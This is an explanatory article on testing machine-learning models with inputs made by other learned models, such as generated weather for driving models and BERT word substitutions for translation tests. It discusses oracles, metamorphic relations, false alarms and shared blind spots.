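# Testing one machine-learning model with inputs made by another, and the risk of shared blind spots

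## Testing a learned system when the right answer is unknown

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking its outputs. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour is learned from examples rather than written line by line. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit those examples. Testers want to know how the model behaves on other inputs, and they now often get those inputs from a second model. For example, an image generator adds snow to a photograph of a dry road, and the tester checks whether a driving model still steers the same way. Similarly, a language model swaps one word in a film review, and the tester checks whether a classifier still calls the review favourable. The model being tested is called the tested system, and the model that makes or alters the inputs is called the generator.

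Testers use a second model to make inputs because hand-written rules rarely produce convincing snow in an image or a natural change of wording in a sentence. But both models may have learned from much the same data. If so, the tests may omit or misjudge some kind of input on which the tested system fails. That kind of input is a shared blind spot. How a shared blind spot arises depends on how people test a system when they don't know the right answers.

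### The oracle problem

Every test needs an oracle, which Barr, Harman and colleagues define in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. They trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. For some programs, an oracle takes almost no effort to create. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, uses the example of a leap-year function. Anyone who knows that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400 can check that the function returns false for 1900.

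There is no comparable rule for deciding whether a photograph shows a pedestrian or a review is favourable. If engineers could write one, they would have much less reason to train a model. Instead, a person looks at each input and labels it with the right answer. Barr and colleagues describe the human as the final source of oracle information when nothing automatic is adequate. Somebody has to pay for this labelling on every new test.

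According to Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, testers often need millions of inputs to be confident in a language model, because language models are very sensitive to phrasing and their failures can be very rare. A team that builds a product on an existing model by putting a few examples in the prompt never assembles a labelled training set, so it usually has no labelled data for testing either. Where several answers would be acceptable, labellers may disagree.

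The oracle problem is the difficulty of reliably judging whether an output is correct. Better ways of producing inputs do not solve it. A generator can produce a million new road scenes, but none comes with the correct steering angle.

### Metamorphic relations

When the right answer is unknown, testers can check whether a system's answers to related inputs are consistent with each other. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed this in a technical report, *Metamorphic Testing*, though with a slightly different emphasis from today's. They had noticed that testers seldom revisit tests that a program has passed, and they wanted to use those tests to derive new ones. The lack of oracles was a second motive.

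Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that reports that the shortest route from point c to point a in a network has length 34, which is hard to confirm if the network is large. But if every link runs in both directions, the shortest route from a to c must also have length 34. And if the reported route goes through b, the shortest distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to 34. Chen and colleagues put an error into the program and showed that these follow-up queries together expose it, without the tester needing to know the true shortest distance.

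A rule of this sort is a metamorphic relation. It states how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a given way, and the change to the input is the transformation. Let p be the function the program ought to compute, i an input, f the transformation, and g the matching change in the output. The relation is then

p(f(i)) = g(p(i)) for every input i.

For the sine function, if f and g both flip the sign, the relation becomes sin(−x) = −sin(x). A tester can run the program on 0.7 and −0.7 and check whether the outputs are opposites, without a table of sines. If f instead adds 2π and g leaves the output unchanged, the relation is sin(x + 2π) = sin(x).

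A metamorphic relation does not have to be an equation. For example, if one text file contains all of another, a word-count program should report at least as many words for the longer file (Lascu, Windsor and colleagues, *Dreaming up Metamorphic Relations*). *GENMORPH* (Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues, 2023) uses a broader definition that covers such cases: whenever two inputs are related in a certain way, their outputs must be related in a corresponding way.

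Tests of learned systems mostly use the kind in which g does nothing. For a transformation t that ought not to matter,

system(t(i)) = system(i).

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a sentiment classifier. Change "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" and the label should stay as it was. For numerical outputs exact equality is too strict, because a steering angle that shifts by half a degree when rain starts is no fault. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, who tested driving models on generated weather, therefore allow an error bound ε and count a failure only when

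|system(t(i)) − system(i)| > ε.

Somebody has to choose ε, and the number of reported failures depends on the choice.

The procedure is to pick a source input, transform it into a follow-up input, run the system on both, and compare the outputs. This saves effort because a person states the relation only once, and it then serves as the oracle for as many pairs of inputs as the generator can supply.

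### What a violation proves, and what a pass proves

The sine relations are theorems, so any violation larger than rounding error proves that the program is wrong. No theorem guarantees that a reworded review keeps its sentiment, so that test depends on label preservation, meaning that the transformation leaves the correct answer unchanged. It also depends on validity, meaning that people still recognise the new input as belonging to the task. When either fails, the tester may get a false alarm, a reported failure caused by a bad test rather than a fault in the tested system.

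Lascu and colleagues ran into this ambiguity with ordinary program libraries. Their tool ran sequences of library calls that a user had declared equivalent, and a mismatch meant either a bug in the library or a mistake in the declaration. The ambiguity is worse with natural language. Terragni's group collected 191 relations from the research literature on language processing, implemented 36 of them in a tool called LLMorph, and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. The failure rate averaged 18% across the relations. The group examined 937 of the violations by hand and found that around 62% were real faults and the rest were false alarms. The 62% covers only tests that reported a violation, so it does not measure how many faults the passing tests missed.

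A system can pass an invariance test and still be wrong, because the test compares the system only with itself. A classifier that gets both versions of a sentence wrong in the same way passes, and one that gives the same answer to every input passes every invariance test. Similarly, a sine program that always returned zero would satisfy both relations above. In the terms used by Barr and colleagues, a true metamorphic relation is a complete oracle, because all correct behaviour satisfies it, but not a sound one, because some incorrect behaviour satisfies it too. Once it is doubtful that a change to the input preserves the label, the oracle is no longer complete either.

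A correct output for one input is weak evidence that a program will handle the next one correctly. Chen and colleagues give a search program that looks for 25 in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly returns position 6. But a bug makes the program skip an element, which a search for either neighbour, 18 or 40, reveals. A passed test shows only that no violation turned up among the inputs tried. When a learned generator supplies those inputs, the value of a passed test depends heavily on which inputs the generator can produce.

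### Generators that learn from data

Four families of model generate most of the test inputs in this field. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three of them, which testers use mainly for images.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. One produces synthetic images, and the other, the discriminator, classifies images as real or synthetic. The first network learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, and so learns to match the look of the training images.

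A variational autoencoder learns a compact description of how its training examples vary. It compresses each example into a short code and then rebuilds the example from the code. Training also keeps the space of codes smooth, so a new code close to existing ones decodes into a new example that resembles the training examples.

Diffusion models are trained on real images with added noise and learn to remove that noise step by step. Applying the same steps to pure noise produces a new image, and a text description can steer the result.

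A masked language model learns to predict a hidden word from the words around it. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known example. Given "The movie is ___", the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and a tester can use the likeliest ones as substitutes. These words fit the context but can change the meaning of the sentence, since "good" and "bad" both fit the blank.

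Large language models, which learn to continue a text, give testers more choice, because a tester can instruct one to rephrase a sentence without changing its meaning. In all these families, the training examples determine what the output looks like, rather than any written rule about weather or grammar.

### Three jobs for a learned model

Besides making the input, the learned model can check that it is still valid, for example that an altered image still looks like a road or that an altered sentence should keep its old label. In the same test, it can also judge whether the tested system's answer is right or whether two answers are equivalent.

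LLMorph uses learned models both to make test inputs and to help judge the outputs. According to Zheng and colleagues, the tool uses language models such as Hermes-2 to rewrite sentences in another style or dialect. It compares outputs using a similarity score from BERT, and Terragni acknowledges that this score effectively becomes part of the oracle. Hermes-2 was also one of the three tested systems, so in some of the tests the same model seems to have both generated the inputs and been tested on them.

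Any of the three jobs can introduce a blind spot. Suppose a sentiment classifier trained on newspaper reviews always treats "sick" as a complaint. It would label "That concert was sick" negative, even though the writer meant it as praise.

- *Making.* A masked language model that learned from similar text fills the blank in "That concert was ___" with "great", "superb" or "dull", and never with "sick". No test reaches the fault.
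- *Vouching.* A tester adds "sick" by hand from a list of slang. A second model, there to confirm that the new sentence means the same as "That concert was great", scores the two as opposites and throws the test out.
- *Judging.* The sentence gets through, the classifier answers "negative", and the comparison with "great" flags a violation. A language model then reviews the flagged cases, takes "sick" to mean ill, and dismisses this one as a false alarm.

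A better generator would fix only the first of these, because in the other two cases the right input existed but a model's verdict kept it from exposing the fault.

The best evidence on how often learned models act as judges comes from tests of ordinary software. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies. In 65 of them, a language model wrote an oracle that some other mechanism then ran. In 16, the model itself was the judge, and in two it validated an oracle from elsewhere. The review excluded studies in which the tested system was a language model, so these proportions may not hold for tests of learned systems. Mughal and Bilal also warn that an oracle based only on a model's own knowledge can be wrong without any sign of the error, and this applies to learned systems too.

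Vouching for metamorphic relations has had less attention. Zheng and colleagues leave it to future work, suggesting that several models independently propose, criticise or validate the relations, alongside review by human experts. They also advise using different model families to generate the tests, take them and judge the results, because shared training data or similar built-in tendencies may distort the evaluation. They offer this as a precaution and do not quantify the distortion.

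Mughal and Bilal rank three ways of using one program as a reference for another by how much independence each provides. A separately developed reference provides the most, a comparison among existing programs provides less, and agreement among several versions written by the same model provides the least.

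## The case for learned image transformations: generated rain and snow

A driving model trained on sunny footage may steer badly in the rain. A test team could add bad weather to footage it already has, which is faster and cheaper than recording the same roads again in bad weather. The team would then check that the model's steering angle barely changes, since the road is the same. Making the added rain look realistic is the hard part.

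### Fog and rain from Photoshop

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, used ordinary image editing. They took their footage and the systems they tested from a public contest held by the online school Udacity, in which the entries predicted a steering angle from dashboard camera footage. They altered the frames in nine ways. They brightened them by adding a constant to every pixel, raised the contrast by multiplying every pixel by a constant, and shifted, scaled, sheared, rotated and blurred them. They made fog and rain by stacking Adobe Photoshop filters.

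Each frame came with the steering angle the human driver had chosen, so the team could measure errors against it. They reported a failure when the squared error on an altered frame was more than λ times the model's mean squared error on the original frames. With λ set to 5, three contest models failed 4,448 times in fog and 741 times in rain. With λ set to 10, the rain failures fell to 63.

The team then checked the reported failures by hand and found 130 false alarms among 6,339. That count is low, but it includes only cases where the model's steering was in fact safe. A dangerous swerve in response to an absurd picture still counted as a fault. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures might not be exactly reproducible in reality, because the position of the sun and the size and angle of the raindrops all vary.

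A year later, Zhang and colleagues built DeepRoad in response to this weakness. They complain that the fog filter seems to dim the whole frame and mix in a smoke texture, whereas the density of real fog varies with depth. The rain filter draws lines over an otherwise sharp picture, but real rain wets the windscreen or the lens and blurs the view. When a driving model swerves in response to such a picture, it is hard to tell whether the model or the test is faulty.

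Snow is harder still, because it changes the texture of the road in one way and the look of the trees beside it in another, and a filter that treats the whole frame alike cannot reproduce that. DeepTest did not include snow. Engineers had also written physical simulations of raindrops and fog, but each handles only one effect. A network that learns from footage can in principle reproduce any weather that somebody has filmed.

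### Snow and rain from YouTube

DeepRoad describes itself as the first use of a GAN for metamorphic testing. It dates from 2018 and its images measure 320 by 240 pixels, so it matters now as the founding work rather than as a guide to what current generators can do.

Zhang and colleagues began with two sets of images for each kind of weather. One held sunny frames from the Udacity recordings, and the other held 1,000 frames from YouTube footage, either 29 minutes of heavy snow or 69 minutes of hard rain. The frames were unpaired, meaning that nobody had filmed the same stretch of road in both conditions. Unpaired frames are much easier to collect, because paired footage hardly exists, but they give the network no example of how a particular sunny frame should look in snow or rain.

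To translate between the piles they used UNIT, a network that Ming-Yu Liu, Thomas Breuel and Jan Kautz had published in 2017. UNIT assumes that a sunny picture and a snowy picture of the same scene share one underlying description, which is a list of numbers called a latent vector. It has three parts for each kind of weather. For sunny images:

- an encoder, E1, turns a sunny image into a latent vector;
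- a generator, G1, turns a latent vector into a sunny image;
- a discriminator, D1, classifies images as real sunny frames or generated ones.

E2, G2 and D2 do the same for snow. If x1 and x2 show the same scene in sun and in snow, then ideally E1(x1) and E2(x2) are the same vector. To put snow on a sunny frame, the tester encodes it with the sunny encoder and decodes it with the snow generator:

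snowy version of x1 = G2(E1(x1)).

Training uses no paired images and combines three losses, which are penalties that training tries to reduce. The reconstruction loss penalises any difference between x1 and G1(E1(x1)), so the latent vector has to carry enough information to rebuild the image. The adversarial loss is the usual GAN loss, in which a generator is trained against a discriminator, and it pushes G2 to produce frames that look like real snow.

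Those two losses alone would allow G2 to turn every sunny frame into some convincing but unrelated snow scene. The cycle-consistency loss discourages this. It translates a sunny frame into snow and back again, and penalises any difference from the original:

x1 ≈ G1(E2(G2(E1(x1)))).

If the snowy version lost a bend in the road, the translation back would have little to rebuild the bend from. The full objective adds all three losses in both directions. Training adjusts the encoders and generators to reduce this total and the discriminators to increase it.

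None of these terms refers to the road or the steering angle, so training encourages label preservation only indirectly. Zhang and colleagues warn that they cannot control what the network produces, so trees or cars may be missing from a generated frame. They also had no good measure of image quality, so they printed examples for readers to judge.

### What DeepRoad counted

After training UNIT, Zhang and colleagues used it to translate two sunny Udacity recordings, totaling 20,826 frames, into snowy and rainy versions. They ran three driving models (Autumn, Chauffeur and Rwightman) on the original and translated frames, and counted a frame as inconsistent if the predicted steering angle changed by more than a set bound. This comparison doesn't use the human driver's steering angle, so it shows that a model's prediction changed but not which prediction was wrong.

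| Weather | Model | More than 10° | More than 20° | More than 30° | More than 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

At the 10-degree bound, snow changed Autumn's output on 56% of the frames and Rwightman's on less than 2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DeepRoad can both find faults and compare the robustness of different models. They note that Autumn and Chauffeur had both ranked above Rwightman in the Udacity contest, so results on the sunny data did not predict which models were more robust.

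### The 5,279 frames

Autumn's count in the rain is strange because it stays the same as the bound rises from 10 to 40 degrees. The other two models' counts drop steeply, as one would expect if rain disturbs some frames a little and a few frames a lot. Autumn's constant count means that rain changed its output by more than 40 degrees on 5,279 frames, by 10 degrees or less on the other 15,547, and never by an amount in between.

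A change of 40 degrees is very large for this task. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) used the same recordings and assumed that the steering scale ran from 25 degrees left to 25 degrees right, though they could not confirm the unit. They treated angles above about 3 degrees as real curves. Autumn's average error on sunny test frames was under one degree on that scale. If the scale is right, a jump of more than 40 degrees from a nearly straight course would put the output outside the range of the steering data, which looks more like a breakdown of the model than a misjudged curve.

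Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it is a purely convolutional network with no memory of earlier images, while Chauffeur draws on the previous 100 frames. But Autumn also depends on more than one frame, because a preprocessing step computes optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the picture from one frame to the next, before the network receives its input.

This suggests a different explanation, though it is an inference from the two designs that Zhang and colleagues did not test. UNIT translates each frame separately, and its training does nothing to keep the blur and texture it adds consistent between neighbouring frames. If these change erratically, the optical flow will contain motion that no car or road could produce. In that case, the translation caused Autumn's errors, and most of the 5,279 failures are false alarms.

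Some evidence from Ul Haq and colleagues fits this explanation. They ran Autumn and Chauffeur on footage from a driving simulator, where each frame follows smoothly from the last. The simulator's artificial look affected Autumn less than Chauffeur. In sunny scenes built to resemble the real recordings, Autumn's average error stayed within 2.5 degrees of its error on matching real footage in 97% of comparisons, against 69% for Chauffeur. They then generated 50 scenarios that could include rain, snow and fog, and each model had an average error of 2.5 degrees or more in 24 of them. So Autumn did no worse than Chauffeur in varied, smoothly rendered conditions, whereas DeepRoad's rain produced more than seven times as many inconsistencies in Autumn as in Chauffeur.

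The comparison isn't clean, because those scenarios varied the roads and traffic along with the weather. Real water on a windscreen also shifts from frame to frame, so Autumn might fail just as badly in a real storm. Running it on real rain footage would help settle the question. Until someone does, Autumn's last place in the robustness ranking is weak evidence about Autumn. The result is also a problem for the case against DeepTest, since better-looking pictures were supposed to make it clear whether the model or the test was at fault, but a frame can look right on its own and still be wrong as part of a video.

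### No wipers, and the same sunshine

The YouTube rain footage showed wipers sweeping across the windscreen. Zhang and colleagues expected the wipers to spoil the generated images, so they manually removed the frames that showed them. The generator therefore learned to produce heavy rain without wipers, and the test images contain none. In a real downpour, however, a dashboard camera repeatedly records a dark blade crossing its view of the road. If a driving model mistook the blade for an obstacle or a lane edge, these tests would not reveal the error.

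People created this gap while trying to make the pictures more realistic, so it did not require shared training data. Judging the finished pictures one at a time would not reveal it, because a rainy frame without a wiper looks normal. The choice of footage further limits the variety of rain, since all of the generated rain seems to come from one recording. Zhang and colleagues cite a single video for each kind of weather, and the one for rain is titled "Rain on a car roof 1 hour asmr".

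The generator's sunny images do overlap with the data used to develop the tested systems. Ul Haq and colleagues report that Autumn and Chauffeur were developed on the Udacity data, with 33,808 frames for training and 5,614 for testing. DeepRoad's sunny images came from the same collection, and one of the two recordings it translated has exactly 5,614 frames, so that recording is almost certainly the contest's test set. The details for Rwightman are not public. The overlap limits the tests to the roads and traffic in Udacity's recordings. If those recordings contain no tunnels, the driving models never learned about tunnels, and DeepRoad never tests them with images of snowy tunnels.

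This overlap is not evidence that DeepRoad missed any particular fault. The snow and rain came from YouTube footage, while the Udacity training frames were all sunny, so the tests included weather that the driving models had never learned from.

A second component of DeepRoad rejects any input too far from the driving model's training images, measuring distance with features from VGGNet, a network pretrained to classify photographs. At a threshold of 2.5, it rejected all of the real rain frames, 85% of the real snow frames and 21% of the sunny ones, which shows how different the rain and snow were from the training images. A car with this component would hand control back to the driver in hard rain, so the failures that DeepRoad found there would not happen on the road.

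Zhang and colleagues ran the guard only on real footage. If they had also run it on the generated frames, they would have had a rough measure of how closely the rain in them resembled real rain.

### What diffusion models changed

DeepRoad needed footage of each new kind of weather and a newly trained translator for it. A pretrained diffusion model needs only a frame and a line of text, such as "change season to autumn". Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, compared three ways of using one:

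- *Instruction-editing* gives the whole frame and the instruction to a model called InstructPix2Pix, which may redraw anything.
- *Inpainting* keeps the road pixels, which a driving simulator can identify exactly, and has the model Stable Diffusion repaint everything else.
- *Inpainting with refinement* then reworks the whole picture so that the road matches its new surroundings, using a map of the original edges to hold the shapes in place.

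A generated frame can bend the road, so they also used a separate network to mark the road pixels in the original and altered frames. The software discards the altered frame unless the two road areas match closely. It discarded about 48% of the instruction-edited frames, 12% of the refined ones and under 1% of the inpainted ones. When they compared its results with human ratings, they found it had wrongly accepted 3 of 87 pairs.

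Their larger change was to test the model while it drove the car. DeepRoad compared answers on recorded frames, where a bad answer has no effect on the next frame. Ul Haq and colleagues had shown why this is too lenient. Autumn's average error, measured frame by frame, was acceptable in 26 of their 50 scenarios, but when it steered the simulated car, small errors built up and the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane in 22 of those 26.

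Baresi and colleagues therefore placed the generator inside the simulator. The simulator renders a view, the generator redraws it, the driving model chooses a steering angle, and the simulator moves the car using its own physics. A failure is a collision or a car leaving its lane, so testers don't have to decide how many degrees of change in the steering angle count as a failure.

Diffusion models are too slow for this loop, taking between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds per frame. Consecutive frames could also differ drastically, the same problem that may have disrupted Autumn. So instead of searching for footage of each condition, the team used the diffusion models to produce 2,000 example pairs per condition and trained a CycleGAN on them to generate the test images. CycleGAN is a GAN-based image translator that, like UNIT, learns by translating images into the new condition and back. It needed about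 12 milliseconds per frame and lengthened a test run only from 15.7 minutes to 16.0.

The team tested four lane-keeping models with each of the three methods under nine conditions, including a sunny afternoon, night and dust storms. These 108 simulations produced 600 failures, compared with 31 under the simulator's built-in conditions. Part of this gap is probably because there were far fewer runs with the built-in conditions.

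Instruction-editing caused 411 of the 600 failures, inpainting 97, and inpainting with refinement 92. Human raters had judged the instruction-edited images the least realistic of the three. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of realism may have misled the driving models, though the images also lay further from the training data, which makes for a harder test. Zhang and colleagues had raised the same problem with DeepTest's fog, and here it casts doubt on about two thirds of the failures. The more realistic methods still produced 189 failures in 72 simulations, so the case for generated scenery doesn't depend on the instruction-edited images.

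Retraining gives a better reason to think many of the failures were real. Baresi and colleagues trained the driving models further on a mixture of original and generated images, then tested them in the simulator's own weather rather than on generated images. Misbehaviour fell by 35% on average and by up to 82% in fog, though some of the improvement could come from the extra training itself. Tian and colleagues ran a similar check in 2017 and cut one model's error in fog from 0.18 to 0.10, but they measured it on images made with the same Photoshop filters, so the model may only have learned to cope with the filters.

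The team also tried a more demanding system, InterFuser, which drives through simulated city traffic using three cameras and a laser scanner. In the simulator's default weather it ran no red lights and hit nothing, but with generated scenery it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. These failures occurred even though the generator altered only the camera images and not the laser readings.

Stable Diffusion was trained on a very large, general collection of captioned pictures, so its images of deserts or dust storms depend little on the data used to train any particular driving model. That reduces the overlap seen in DeepRoad, but it doesn't guarantee variety. Song and colleagues, who surveyed 91 studies of generative AI in driving tests, list poor generalisation to underrepresented data among the common limitations. Rare situations are underrepresented almost by definition, and they are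 often the ones testers most want.

### Predicting crashes with generated snow

Nothing confirms a violation found by DeepRoad, because no car crashed. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) uses recordings that do contain crashes. Its digital twin, a virtual replica of a system and its surroundings, combines the Udacity simulator with Stable Diffusion XL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. The framework tests DAVE-2, a steering network designed by Nvidia.

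The researchers wrote three metamorphic relations. One alters the background slightly, one adds snow that partly hides the road, and one narrows the lane. In each case, the steering should stay within a margin of its original value. They set the strength of the alteration to 0.2, which keeps the new frame close to the old one, and smoothed the predictions over time before comparing them. They treated a violation as a warning that the car was about to crash.

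The snow relation did best, warning of 141 of 196 crashes, followed by altering the background with 137 and narrowing the lane with 135. The best of the older methods in the comparison, which raises an alarm when a network cannot reconstruct the current frame well, warned of 108. These warnings are more persuasive than a count of changed answers because the crashes happened in the simulator and the generator played no part in causing them.

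The study's claim to higher precision is much weaker. Precision is the share of warnings that were correct, and the study reports 0.66 for snow against 0.37 for that older method. But the snow relation was tested on only 480 safe cases and the older method on 2,848, so the snow relation had fewer chances to raise a false alarm. It did so on 15% of its safe cases. At that rate it would have raised about 427 false alarms on the larger set, for a precision of about 0.25. The comparison also lists DeepRoad as catching only 44 crashes, but that entry is probably its guard against unfamiliar inputs, not its snow generator.

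Baresi and colleagues left snow and rain out of their experiments because a slippery road can require a different steering angle from a dry road of the same shape. DeepRoad's 10-degree bound is probably loose enough to allow for that difference on a highway, where most angles are only a few degrees. The problem is worse in a closed loop, where the camera image would show snow while the simulated tyres still gripped dry tarmac. A model that had correctly learned to steer more gently on snow could then run wide on a bend and be marked as a failure.

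## The case for learned text transformations: words filled in by a language model

A tester can replace a word in a sentence with a synonym from a thesaurus and check that a translator or a sentiment classifier treats the new sentence like the old one. This is harder than it looks, because whether two words are interchangeable depends on the sentence around them. "Firm" and "difficult" are both synonyms of "hard", but only "difficult" can replace it in "a hard exam".

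Word vectors automate the thesaurus and inherit this weakness. A word vector is a list of numbers that a model learns for each word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between words a and b is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

sim(a, b) = (v_a · v_b) / (|v_a| |v_b|).

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used word vectors to choose replacement words in TransRepair, the translation-testing tool described in *Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation*. They treated two words as interchangeable only if their similarity exceeded 0.9 in two separately trained sets of vectors. "One" and "another" still met this threshold, and swapping them turned "a good one" into "a good another". They therefore ran a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence,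 and discarded any sentence in which the new word had a different part of speech from the old one.

That filter can't catch every bad swap, because a word has the same vector in every sentence. *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) gives the example of "fork" and "plate". Both are nouns and their vectors may well be similar, so "He came to a fork in the road" could become "He came to a plate in the road".

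Strict thresholds keep out most of the nonsense but leave few tests. Sun and colleagues report that 99% of TransRepair's inputs were valid. For *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance* (2020), Gupta, He and colleagues rebuilt TransRepair from its description and had to lower the threshold to 0.8 to get close to the published number of word pairs. At that threshold, it produced about 400 sentences from 200 news sentences, while a tool that used BERT produced about 4,000.

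BERT does better because it uses the context. With "fork" hidden in "He came to a ___ in the road", a good masked language model should rank "bend" far above "plate". Google trained BERT on about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, which include many sentences about roads.

The suggestions can still change the meaning. *Towards better substitution-based word sense induction* (2019) reports that BERT rated "eyes" a probable substitute for "dogs" in "my dogs are brown". The resulting sentence, "my eyes are brown", is good English but is about something else. Whether that makes a test invalid depends on the metamorphic relation.

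### Structure-invariant testing

He and colleagues chose a relation that tolerates a change of meaning. If two sentences differ by one word of the same part of speech, their translations should have much the same grammatical structure. Their method, structure-invariant testing (SIT), works like this:

1. Take a source sentence and mask one noun or adjective. Keep BERT's k likeliest replacements that have the same part of speech, and repeat for every other noun and adjective in the sentence.
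2. Send the original and all its variants to the translator.
3. Parse each translation.
4. Measure how far the structure of each variant's translation is from the structure of the original's translation. If any distance exceeds a threshold, report the original together with its farthest variants.

The best-performing version used dependency parsing, which labels the link between each word and the word it depends on, such as subject, object or modifier. Let n_r(T) be the number of links of type r in translation T. The distance between two translations is

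d(T, T′) = Σ_r |n_r(T) − n_r(T′)|.

Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, and the translation was still correct when "smart" was replaced with "cute". In both translations, the adjective modifies "people", and "people" is linked to "live". The swap changes a word but none of the counts, so the distance should be zero. With "tall", however, the Chinese meant "I live on campus, I am tall." The word for "people" is missing, along with its links, and a new clause describes the speaker. The counts no longer match, and SIT uses such mismatches to find errors. Someone who reads Chinese is needed only to check the report.

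Smart, cute and tall people are different people, but that doesn't matter here. A sentiment test could not be so relaxed.

### 64 issues in Google Translate, 70 in Bing

He and colleagues tested English-to-Chinese translation on 200 sentences from CNN's politics and business pages. SIT found 64 faulty issues in Google Translate and 70 in Bing Microsoft Translator, with "top-1 accuracy" of 69.5% and 70%. These 2019 results are weak evidence of how well current systems translate. They matter because they showed that a language model could supply the test sentences.

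Each issue is a report about one source sentence. It counted as accurate if the translation of either the original or the farthest variant contained an error, even if that error did not cause the change in structure. The translators made many errors on the unaltered news sentences, which averaged 19 words. The reported issues included 55 distinct errors in Google's translations of these originals. A crude version of SIT, which only counted how many characters differed between the two translations, reached 55% accuracy for Google and 58.8% for Bing. Comparing grammar therefore added about 11 to 15 percentage points. There is no figure for pairs picked at random, which would show how much the crude comparison contributed.

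Errors that appeared only in the variants are better evidence for the generator. The team found 45 such errors for Google and 32 for Bing when it checked only the farthest variant in each report, and 79 and 66 when it checked the top three. In one case, the original sentence described some institutions as "bastions of privilege", and Google translated it correctly. BERT changed the phrase to "prisoners of privilege", which Google translated as the privilege of prisoners, reversing the relationship between the two nouns.

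Testers can also trade quantity for accuracy. Raising the distance threshold from 4 to 15 when testing Bing produced fewer reports, but 86% of them contained an error.

### What SIT cannot reach

BERT suggests only the k most probable replacements, so a less probable one never becomes a test, however badly the translator would handle it. Gupta and colleagues describe how the Norwegian Olympic team's chefs used Google Translate to order 1,500 eggs in South Korea in 2018 and received 15,000. Replacing "1500" with "15000" could expose the fault in theory, but Gupta and colleagues concede in a footnote that BERT might never suggest that number.

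This is the most direct way a shared blind spot could arise in this kind of test. BERT's ranking reflects which words are common in which contexts, and the translator's training data probably contained those same combinations most often. If so, choosing the k most likely words favours sentences the translator handles well. This is plausible but unmeasured, since nobody here compared failure rates for words high and low on BERT's list. "Prisoners of privilege" shows that a word from near the top can still expose a fault.

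SIT replaces only nouns and adjectives, to avoid strange sentences, so it never varies a verb, an adverb, a preposition or a "not". It misses any fault that only a different verb would trigger.

Comparing structures misses other errors. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same types of link in the same numbers, so the distance between them is zero. A wrong noun in place of the right one goes undetected for the same reason. In *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation*, Xie, Jin and colleagues (2023) examined what SIT missed when testing Google's English-to-Chinese service. They attributed 52.9% of the misses to comparing structure without meaning, and another 41.2% to comparing whole sentences at once, since a small error may barely change the overall similarity. In one pair, Google translated "taking down listing" as removing something from the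 shelves in one sentence and as deleting a list in the other, and the distance stayed below the threshold.

Like any invariance test, SIT misses errors that appear in every version of a sentence. The SIT paper, by He and colleagues, opens with a father who used Google Translate to read a Zurich Zoo notice. The notice gave children free entry on their birthday, but the translation left out the birthday. If the translator drops that phrase no matter which noun the tester changes, all the translations agree and SIT reports no error.

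SIT's parser is also a neural network, trained on sentences that people annotated by hand, so SIT has one learned model making the inputs and another inside the oracle. He and colleagues list three causes of false alarms: the parser can make mistakes, BERT could turn "on the way" into "on the fact", and a sentence may have two correct translations with different structures, such as "10 years from now" and "after 10 years". They discuss the parser only as a source of false alarms, but it could also hide a fault by assigning an ordinary structure to a garbled translation. Parsers learn mostly from well-formed sentences, so one would expect them to be least reliable on garbled ones.

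### Same generator, different relation

Gupta and colleagues proposed PatInv, which reverses SIT's relation. Sentences with different meanings should have different translations, so PatInv looks for pairs with identical translations. Like SIT, it uses BERT to replace a word, but it discards synonyms using two online dictionaries. It also replaces verbs, adverbs and possessive pronouns. It checks the output by comparing the two translations as strings, without a parser.

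One test sentence stated that the American South "has emerged as a hub" of car manufacturing. When "emerged" was changed to "died", the Chinese translation still described the South as having become a hub. The translator seems to have translated the sentence one would expect rather than the one it received. The same tendency caused some of PatInv's false alarms. When the tool deleted a word and left "Three later, Holmes was indicted", the translator supplied the missing "months". A few examples don't establish a pattern, but they suggest that unexpected words are a good place to look for faults, and a short list of likely words is weakest at supplying them.

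Using the same 200 sentences as SIT, PatInv found 308 erroneous translations in Google Translate and 223 in Bing across Hindi and Chinese. Its precision averaged 56.6% before an optional filter. For Chinese, SIT and TransRepair together had found only 18 of the 213 erroneous translations that PatInv found in Google, and 18 of the 218 in Bing. PatInv generated nearly eight times as many sentences as SIT, which must account for part of the difference. But PatInv and SIT both took their words from BERT. Words from BERT could therefore expose many of the errors SIT missed, and SIT missed them because of which words it altered and what it compared.

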